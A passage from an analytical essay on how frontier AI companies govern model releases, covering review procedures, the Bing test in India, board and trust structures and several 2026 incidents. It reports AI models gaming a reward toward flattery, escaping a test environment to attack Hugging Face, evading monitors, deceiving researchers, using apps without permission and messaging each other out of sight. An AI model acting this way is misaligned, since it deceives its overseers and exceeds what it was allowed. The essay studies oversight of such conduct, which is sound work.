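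These extra approvals are sensible because a chief executive who wants to launch a model can usually point to a rival that is about to launch one too. The board and the trust can ask how strong the evidence about the rival is, but most of that evidence will come from management. Anthropic's executives also judge whether marginal risk played a "major role", and a report that put more weight on the model's benefits might not need the extra approvals.

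OpenAI's version has more conditions but requires fewer approvals. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The framework does not require board approval. The public announcement is the most useful condition because it lets competitors and journalists dispute OpenAI's account of the facts.

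### Google DeepMind and the joint board with Microsoft

Google DeepMind gives release decisions to councils. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, once a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the model's risks are acceptable. A governance body must find the case adequate before general release. Google names several bodies that could do this, including a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council led by Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, but it is unclear from the framework which of them would rule on a given model.

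Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board because both companies could put OpenAI's models into products. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that the board approved decisions by either company to deploy models above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4.

| Review | Who advises | Who decides | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The decision-maker, or the board of directors by reversing the decision |
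| Anthropic | Internal experts and critics of the Risk Report | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Either of them by withholding approval; also the board or the trust if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who write the safety case | A governance council | The council, by rejecting the safety case |
| Microsoft and OpenAI (as described in 2023) | Staff of the two companies | The joint Deployment Safety Board | The joint board, if the company tells it about the release |

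The joint board failed in one of its first important cases, even though it looks like the strongest check in the table because neither company could approve its own release.

### The test of GPT-4 in India

In late 2022, months before the public release of GPT-4, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. In June 2024, Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* reported, citing former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, that the tests had gone ahead without the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had included an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed them beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that the joint board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

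OpenAI's directors also heard about the tests late. According to the journalist Keach Hagey, one director learned of them from an employee after a long board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned them. Hagey also reported that Altman had told directors the joint board had approved three new GPT-4 features. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one.

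It is still unclear who at Microsoft authorised the tests and whether that person knew about the joint board's rule. Someone may have thought that a small trial did not count as a deployment, an understandable mistake because companies often use small trials to find problems before launch. But the trial involved real users, and the reports of strange behaviour suggest that a review beforehand could have been useful. A rule that applies to deployments needs to specify how many users a trial must have to count as one.

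OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, gave the company a more detailed review process of its own. That process alone would not have prevented the tests in India, because a partner that already has a copy of a model can use it without asking. Microsoft corrected its public statement, but neither company has said whether the joint board's rules changed. A technical control would be more reliable. For example, OpenAI could keep a new model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) encrypted until the joint board recorded its approval.

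### The GPT-4o update and the limits of what reviewers look for

The reviewers never saw the model before the test in India. OpenAI's testers did try the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 before its release and had doubts about it, but the company gave more weight to the favourable test results.

Those results were less independent than they appeared. OpenAI later traced the flattery to several changes that had each looked helpful, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's small trial with users measured something close to the new signal. People tend to enjoy flattery, so a model that had learned to please them was likely to do well in the trial. Unlike the trial results, the testers' vague unease did not depend on users' approval.

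The Preparedness Framework would not have helped, because sycophancy is not one of its tracked risks. Ten days before the update, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the list, saying it would handle that risk through its rules for models and a ban on using its products for political campaigning. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and agreed only that society must also respond to persuasive AI. The old category would probably not have stopped the update either, because its highest threshold was a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests, and GPT-4o was nowhere near that. The episode shows that a review limited to catastrophes leaves other harms to the ordinary launch process, where a safety team may have less say.

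OpenAI did not name the person who approved the update. It promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and said it would also let some users volunteer for an early test phase and announce even subtle updates. Testing with volunteers has the same weakness as the original trial unless OpenAI asks them about more than whether they like the answers.

### GPT-6 Astra: slowed in August, released in September

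OpenAI's framework faced its most serious test in the summer of 2026, when some of the company's models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI immediately paused work on its research computers in which frontier models could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It also stopped some training for two weeks to strengthen its defences.

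Then a different model, Astra, did unexpectedly well in internal tests. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, cites a few days of evaluations and expert judgement. OpenAI was right not to wait for proof that Astra was dangerous, because a rule that required certainty would have allowed development to continue for the weeks it took to run better tests.

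OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and let other work continue. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the drawbacks. The company's largest planned training run was on hold, and the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Automated monitors now examine the model's reasoning and actions. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If the teams cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, the reverse of what many product reviewers described.

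It is debatable whether OpenAI fully followed its framework, which requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Within a day, OpenAI stopped some of the work and set new requirements for the rest. It complied if those requirements met that standard, but the framework did not define the standard in advance, so OpenAI wrote it under pressure for a model it wanted to release. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, it was still using the thresholds from April 2025.

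OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical. The evidence in its *Path to Astra* (2026) includes a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during it. In tests led by experts, Astra also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the underlying computer.

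The evidence for releasing it was a comparison with the previous model:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused prohibited cyber requests designed to get round its safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to attack surrounding security systems instead of solving an assigned task | 56% of tests | None |

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It initially limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

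In the first test, Astra still accepted 8.5% of the prohibited requests, so OpenAI needs its other safeguards, such as filters and account checks, to catch many of these. The second result, though apparently perfect, is harder to interpret because the test was based on the Hugging Face attack, and a model may avoid a familiar kind of misconduct without being reliable elsewhere. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at hiding its intentions. When instructed to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded on these limitations in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the document that reports its tests. It added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, a caveat that would have been more useful to customers before the launch.

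In its announcements, OpenAI attributes these decisions to "we" and names no decision-maker. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should have assessed both reports, and Altman or a delegate should have made the decision. OpenAI did not publish the group's recommendation or say whether the board's committee reviewed it. It also never gave an original release date. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the planned timing was unclear, so outsiders cannot tell how long the review delayed Astra's release. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily.

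### GPT-6.1 Astra and the cost of holding back

A few weeks later OpenAI reportedly cancelled a launch altogether. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks, including using apps without permission.

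The cancellation is stronger evidence of an effective review than the August delay, because OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready. The reported fault was also in the model's character, which is harder to measure than its skill at hacking. But there is less public evidence about the cancellation. It comes from a newspaper report and does not establish who made the decision, how often the model misbehaved, or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended cancellation. Cancelling was also easier because OpenAI had other new models to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller models the week before.

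Anthropic faced something closer to that situation in 2022. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* magazine that Amodei kept the first version of Claude inside the company that summer for more safety testing, partly because a release might have set off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November and led a new market. Anthropic released Claude to the public the following March. The delay gave Anthropic more time for testing but did not prevent the race.

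### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

For years, OpenAI had a Preparedness team that assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company disbanded the team at the end of July 2026, which would have been about a week before the Astra warning. According to the report, OpenAI described the change as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public, and gave responsibility for biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams.

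OpenAI denied the *Financial Times* report. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggested. In both, senior specialists are in charge of separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They differ on whether a team still exists that considers the risks together. This matters because some dangers involve more than one of these risks. For example, a model that is good at both hacking and AI research might break into the computers that train its successor, and neither specialist would necessarily be responsible for that possibility.

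Specialists who work closely with engineers, like the Superalignment researchers whom OpenAI moved in 2024, may spot problems earlier than a separate team would. If all the specialists report to Jain, she can combine their findings, and the Safety Advisory Group can do so again when it reviews a release. But the arrangement's independence then depends heavily on one executive, whose pay and job depend on the company's leaders.

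### Can companies bind themselves with rules they can rewrite?

The most common objection to these frameworks is that the company that wants to release a model also writes the test the model has to pass. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group comments on proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and the chief executive or a delegate decides, so the same person can approve both a model and the rule that allows it. Anthropic separates these two roles a little more. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the trust, and the company publishes the new text on or before the day it takes effect.

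Anthropic made the largest change to its policy in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone.

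Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might not make the world safer. If it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and Anthropic would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's other reasons for the rewrite were practical. The old policy assigned each capability level a list of required controls, which Anthropic came to consider too rigid. The tests had also stopped giving clear results. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an important threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

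Critics reply that the old promise mattered because it would apply even when stopping was expensive. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told *Time* that he understood the change but worried that danger could grow a little with each model without ever triggering an alarm. A fixed threshold sets a definite point at which a company has to stop and explain itself.

Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a model capable of automating AI research, cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards and its own are worse. These conditions are unlikely to hold when several companies are closely matched and secretive, which is when a promise to wait would be most valuable. Axios' *OpenAI's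 Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) questioned whether developers would slow themselves down or let financial ambitions override their concerns.

Anthropic's argument still has some merit, because a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives the public false confidence, and dropping it openly beforehand is more honest. The new policy also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. But the company made the change when the old rule was becoming inconvenient, so it is hard to separate its reasons from its interests.

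Smaller revisions show the same difficulty. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. For example, it had completed one set of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to provide the required safety margin. It judged that the lapses posed minimal danger, then extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Both changes may have been sensible, since rushed tests can be poor and Anthropic said that nobody could yet calculate the margin reliably. But a company can keep a good compliance record by relaxing the requirements it misses.

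Some revisions have tightened the rules. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed access to the fully unredacted reports, which it now promises to show to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. It said the growing company needed to protect very sensitive information. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version, so outsiders can at least debate each one.

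On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. The timing could suggest that Anthropic loosened the standard to allow the release. Anthropic explained that the main danger was misuse by large numbers of people, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model made little difference. This explanation is plausible, but a company could avoid the suspicion by applying looser rules only to models it has not yet begun to train. Anthropic would then have had to protect Opus 4 against those insiders or delay its release.

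## Boards of directors, trusts and controlling shareholders

At OpenAI the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and at Anthropic the chief executive shares that decision with one other person. A board of directors can normally replace the chief executive, so it has power over releases even if it doesn't review test results. The board in turn depends on whoever chooses its members. At most large companies investors choose them, but at several AI developers a founder or a parent company does. A charitable foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, and a trust chooses most of Anthropic's.

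### What directors can do and what limits them

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law puts a company's business under the direction of its board. Directors hire and dismiss the chief executive, set senior pay and approve budgets. They can also adopt policies that staff must follow; Wren's directors, for example, could rule that no assistant may accept a contract without the customer's approval. Directors can also demand information, such as a list of the tests that staff did not have time to run.

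Most directors work part-time and have other careers. Suppose one of Wren's directors gives the company 250 hours a year, or about six working weeks. Accounts, pay and hiring take up most of that time, so the director spends one afternoon on the email assistant. Managers write the papers for that afternoon and decide who presents them. The director can ask for more, but only after noticing that something is missing. One OpenAI director learned about the Bing tests in India from an employee, not from Altman.

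Directors also need other people's cooperation after they vote. Investors can withhold money and staff can resign, and either could make the company very hard for a new chief executive to run. A board that foresees this may put up with conduct it would otherwise punish.

### Public benefit duties and who can enforce them

Directors of a public benefit corporation have a wider duty than directors of an ordinary Delaware company, who work mainly for its shareholders. Anthropic described this duty in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a document for investors, before it sold shares to the public. The company said its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom it materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

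The duty protects cautious directors from lawsuits more than it forces careless ones to change, because the law does not specify how much weight each interest gets. In the earlier launch example, Wren would gain $10 million and bear $5 million of a $20 million expected harm. Directors who consider only the shareholders have a reason to launch, while directors of a public benefit corporation may count the whole $20 million and refuse. But they may also weigh the harm and launch anyway. A court would probably let either decision stand if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in the decision and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could accept.

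Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, they can instead own $2 million of its shares, if that is less. Wren's customers and their landlords could not sue on this ground.

Going public therefore made Anthropic's duty much easier to enforce. Shortly before the listing, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, put the company's expected value at $1.5 trillion, 2% of which is $30 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives a closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, at which $2 million buys about 22,500 shares. A few worried employees could own that many between them. They would still have to persuade a court that the directors had failed to balance the interests at all, or had done so unreasonably.

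A company can also give up the status. Elon Musk's xAI, a Nevada company, dropped it in 2024, and the public found out more than a year later, when CNBC reported on the company's filings.

Charities have a stronger enforcer in the attorney general, who in Delaware represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes those people, for OpenAI's nonprofit parent, as "all of humanity". But an attorney general has many other duties and depends on the company for most of the facts. No official has a comparable role at Anthropic, which has never been a charity.

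### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's board looked unusually independent. The company was controlled by a nonprofit, whose directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Investors had no vote in choosing the directors, and Microsoft had committed about $13 billion without getting a board seat.

On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board, and he resigned that day. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision just before the public did.

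Staff had money at stake as well as loyalty. Investors were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis made the sale unlikely to go ahead. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and made clear that their colleagues could join them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

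Altman returned to the job four days after the board dismissed him. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. D'Angelo stayed and worked with two new directors, the software executive Bret Taylor and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers.

Nobody took away the directors' legal power. What changed was the value of using it. Suppose they rated OpenAI's prospects for fulfilling its mission at 70 with Altman in charge, 100 under a trusted successor, and 10 if the staff left for Microsoft. If q is the chance that the staff leave, the dismissal makes sense when

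100(1 − q) + 10q > 70,

so q has to be below one third. The figures are invented, but by Monday almost everyone had signed the letter and q was close to 1. Microsoft did not need a vote to bring this about. It only had to offer jobs.

If the board had explained its reasons and lined up a successor whom staff respected, fewer people might have threatened to leave, and the company might have coped better without those who did. Raising the value of the worst outcome from 10 to 40 would make the dismissal worthwhile at any q below one half.

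The people involved still disagree about why OpenAI's board removed Altman. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not disclosed owning OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. She said the directors kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to undermine it. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo for the board's independent directors (Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo) that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, who briefly replaced Altman.

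Taylor and Summers gave a different account in *The Economist*, writing that an outside review had rejected the idea that safety concerns made it necessary to replace Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which carried out the review for the new board, found that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not worries about the safety of OpenAI's products. In its March 2024 summary of the review, OpenAI said that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. It also said that the directors had moved fast, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

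The review deserves some weight, because the lawyers interviewed dozens of people and read thousands of documents. But the board that commissioned it had already taken Altman back, and OpenAI published only a summary. Trust and safety are also harder to separate than the review suggests, because part-time directors learn about safety mostly from the chief executive. If they stop believing what they hear, they cannot oversee safety, even if every product so far has been harmless.

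### OpenAI's foundation and its Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and OpenAI changed the plan. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation and owns 26% of it.

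The foundation's control comes from a special class of shares, not from its 26% stake. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors while it keeps those shares. It can also remove them, but that power is not described as "sole", so someone else may have it too. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create new shares that can vote on directors.

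OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty than Anthropic's on safety and security issues, where they must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests. In the Wren example, they could not weigh the $10 million gain against the harm unless the money itself served the mission.

OpenAI's directors may consider profit when they decide matters of product quality, but not when they decide safety issues. A model that helps someone build a weapon is clearly a safety issue, but one that flatters its users, like the GPT-4o update of April 2025, could be either. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published its interpretation of what counts as a safety issue.

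The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, made up of some of its directors. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own thresholds. The agreement promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, a right that a separate contract was to set out. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

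Most of this already existed. In February 2025, eight months before the restructuring, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee could delay a release until it was satisfied about safety. But at that time OpenAI could have changed the committee's powers without telling anyone. Now it must give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change. Neither side can end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court would settle disputes about it. For the largest changes, such as a new mission or a sale of the company, the foundation must give 21 days' notice, and the attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not the power to veto a change.

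### The same people on both boards

Almost all of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. The foundation could remove the company's directors for a reckless decision, but most of the people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves.

The agreements with the two states include several measures to offset this. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The foundation also had a year to find a second director who would serve only on its own board. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026, about a month before the deadline. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He was also one of the first five trustees at Anthropic.

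Directors who sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards must take annual training on their duties to each. The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide the training, so the company helps to teach these directors how to put the foundation first. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning that they are not managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides who qualifies. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website.

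Shared directors are useful because they know the business and hear about problems as they arise. A separate foundation board might be more willing to object but know less about which decisions to question. Kolter's right to attend meetings is meant to give him that knowledge without the conflict of interest. However, two people cannot outvote the rest of the foundation's board. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with both roles "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

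The foundation has its own financial stake in OpenAI, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. If delaying a release reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the foundation would lose about $2 billion that it could otherwise give away. Committee members must ignore this when they consider a release.

The committee's main practical weakness may be its lack of staff. Its members are part-time. In September 2026 there was no public evidence that the foundation had employed anyone to help them oversee the company, and the foundation had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If that is how the work is divided, the committee would depend on the company's own safety staff for nearly all its information.

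### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic went public in November 2026, raising nearly $120 billion, including the proceeds of a private sale to seven technology companies. It has five classes of shares, most of which separate voting rights from economic rights.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders | Yes |
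| F (one share) | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

The board has seven seats. The trust fills four of them, although one of those appointments needs extra approval. The founders effectively choose the other three because they hold a majority of the general vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders own roughly 10% of the company. If all seven founders keep a pledge to give away 80% of their holdings, they will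 own about 2% and still have a majority of the general vote.

If most of the founders cannot agree how to use their special share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups, each serving a three-year term. To replace the directors, an investor would have to win elections in more than one year, and would still not control the trust's seats.

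Investors without votes can still have influence. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares. Several of Anthropic's suppliers have contracts that set out when it can draw on their financing or what happens if it fails to pay rent. Zinner cautions that these rights are not evidence that any supplier has pressured the company. OpenAI faced a similar risk in 2023, when Microsoft was an investor without a vote.

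The trust is independent of investors in ways that most boards are not. Anthropic describes it as a body of financially disinterested trustees. There are five places, and the existing trustees fill any gap by majority vote. Each trustee serves for a year at a time and can be reappointed without limit. In late October 2026 there were four trustees:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation
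- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

The trustees are distinguished, but none has made a career in AI safety. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may matter less if the trust's main job is to choose good directors, but it matters more when trustees have to judge a technical argument about a particular model.

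Anthropic's trust has limited formal powers over a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Just before the filing, a *Wall Street Journal* article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), had described a stronger trust that could block important decisions under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a LessWrong post, loops read the company's charter in early October and found that the trust had a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as handing a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust could then ask its directors to stop them. These accounts could all be partly right, because the agreement that governs the trust was still unpublished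 when loops wrote.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the trust more direct influence. The policy requires the trust's approval for decisions that rely heavily on marginal risk, and since April 2026 it has let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. These reviews could help trustees who lack technical expertise, because management would not choose the reviewers alone. But the board can amend the policy, whereas the trust's right to elect directors is in the charter, which is harder to change.

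Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule in the prospectus requiring a decision about a dangerous model to go to the board.

### What a vacancy or a rule change could do

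Directors appointed by the trust lost their four-to-three majority on Anthropic's board in May 2026, when one of them, the technology executive Jay Kreps, left. loops found his seat still vacant in October. With the board split three to three, the charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. On most matters, he could therefore have carried a vote against all the trust's directors. There is no sign that this happened, but the trust could have removed that possibility by filling the seat sooner.

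Management also gets advance notice of new trustees, because the trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they add a colleague. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules would normally require such a committee to be independent, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the board. The notice gives Daniela Amodei a chance to object before the vote, but not the power to choose a trustee.

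The trust's share has no expiry date, but other people can change its powers. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large. It argued that an experiment needed a way out if it went wrong. The charter in force just before the listing let shareholders convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust after the listing.

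Employees could be a useful safeguard, because they know the company and many joined it out of concern about AI. But they also own stock, so if trustees tried to stop a profitable model, staff would be voting on a dispute that affected their own savings. OpenAI's staff had a similar financial stake when they signed the letter in 2023. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on the several thousand employees who could help to overrule them is a similar gamble.

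In 2024 Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told *Time* that directors appointed by the trust still have duties to shareholders. The magazine concluded that they probably could not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board had done. That seems too pessimistic about the law. Directors of a public benefit corporation may put the public interest ahead of profit if they weigh both, and a court would be reluctant to reinstate a chief executive they had dismissed after a careful process. Israel's point is more convincing as a prediction of how directors will behave, since most people avoid decisions that could get them sued.

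### Companies with one controlling owner

Meta's directors have the legal right to dismiss Mark Zuckerberg, just as OpenAI's directors had the right to dismiss Altman. But Zuckerberg owns special shares with ten votes each and controls about 61% of the votes, more than all other shareholders combined. At the next election, he could vote out any director who had opposed him, without needing support from staff.

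Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 US technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, shares in technology companies with such structures have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. These figures suggest that giving up votes has not hurt investors, but they don't measure the effects on anyone else.

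Investors cannot dismiss a controlling founder, so the founder is free to delay a product for six months if it seems dangerous. But the company's caution then depends on one person's judgement, which nobody can correct. When Zuckerberg reportedly complained that safety restrictions made Meta's chatbots boring, employees who disagreed had nobody above him to appeal to.

Google DeepMind's parent company is Google, whose chief executive can replace DeepMind's leaders. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in Alphabet, which owns both companies. A parent company can be a useful check because it has other businesses and a reputation to protect. But Google also sells DeepMind's models, and the directors who oversee DeepMind answer to the same controlling shareholders.

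Anthropic's founders have almost as much control over general votes as Zuckerberg has at Meta, but Anthropic's general vote elects only three of its seven directors, while Meta's elects the whole board. Without the trust, Anthropic's founders would control the company, as Zuckerberg controls Meta.

### Has anyone overruled management?

Sceptics argue that these structures have not been shown to work. Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the trust remove a director or block a decision. At OpenAI, the directors' one clear attempt to use their strongest power, removing the chief executive, failed.

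Kolter testified in May 2026, in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that OpenAI's committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had caused delays in many other cases. He also said there had been no pushback. This shows that the committee has done more than approve what management sends it. But if management agreed each time, the testimony does not show whether it would still agree when the company had a strong commercial reason to refuse.

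The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 raised doubts about how much the committee is told. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's AI agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised message board since May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these events at the time. Its authority covers development as well as release, but it can only halt a test it knows about. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing the investigation.

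Anthropic's trust has a shorter record. It has held the right to elect four directors since February 2026, and its visible acts are appointments. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, assesses its progress on AI safety and on sharing the benefits of AI, and ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust. In the foreword, Daniela Amodei writes of the company's progress, "I wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith." Trustees could use the trust's commentary to disagree with management in public, as Meta's Oversight Board does. Publishing it themselves as well would be better evidence of independence, because it now appears in a company document.

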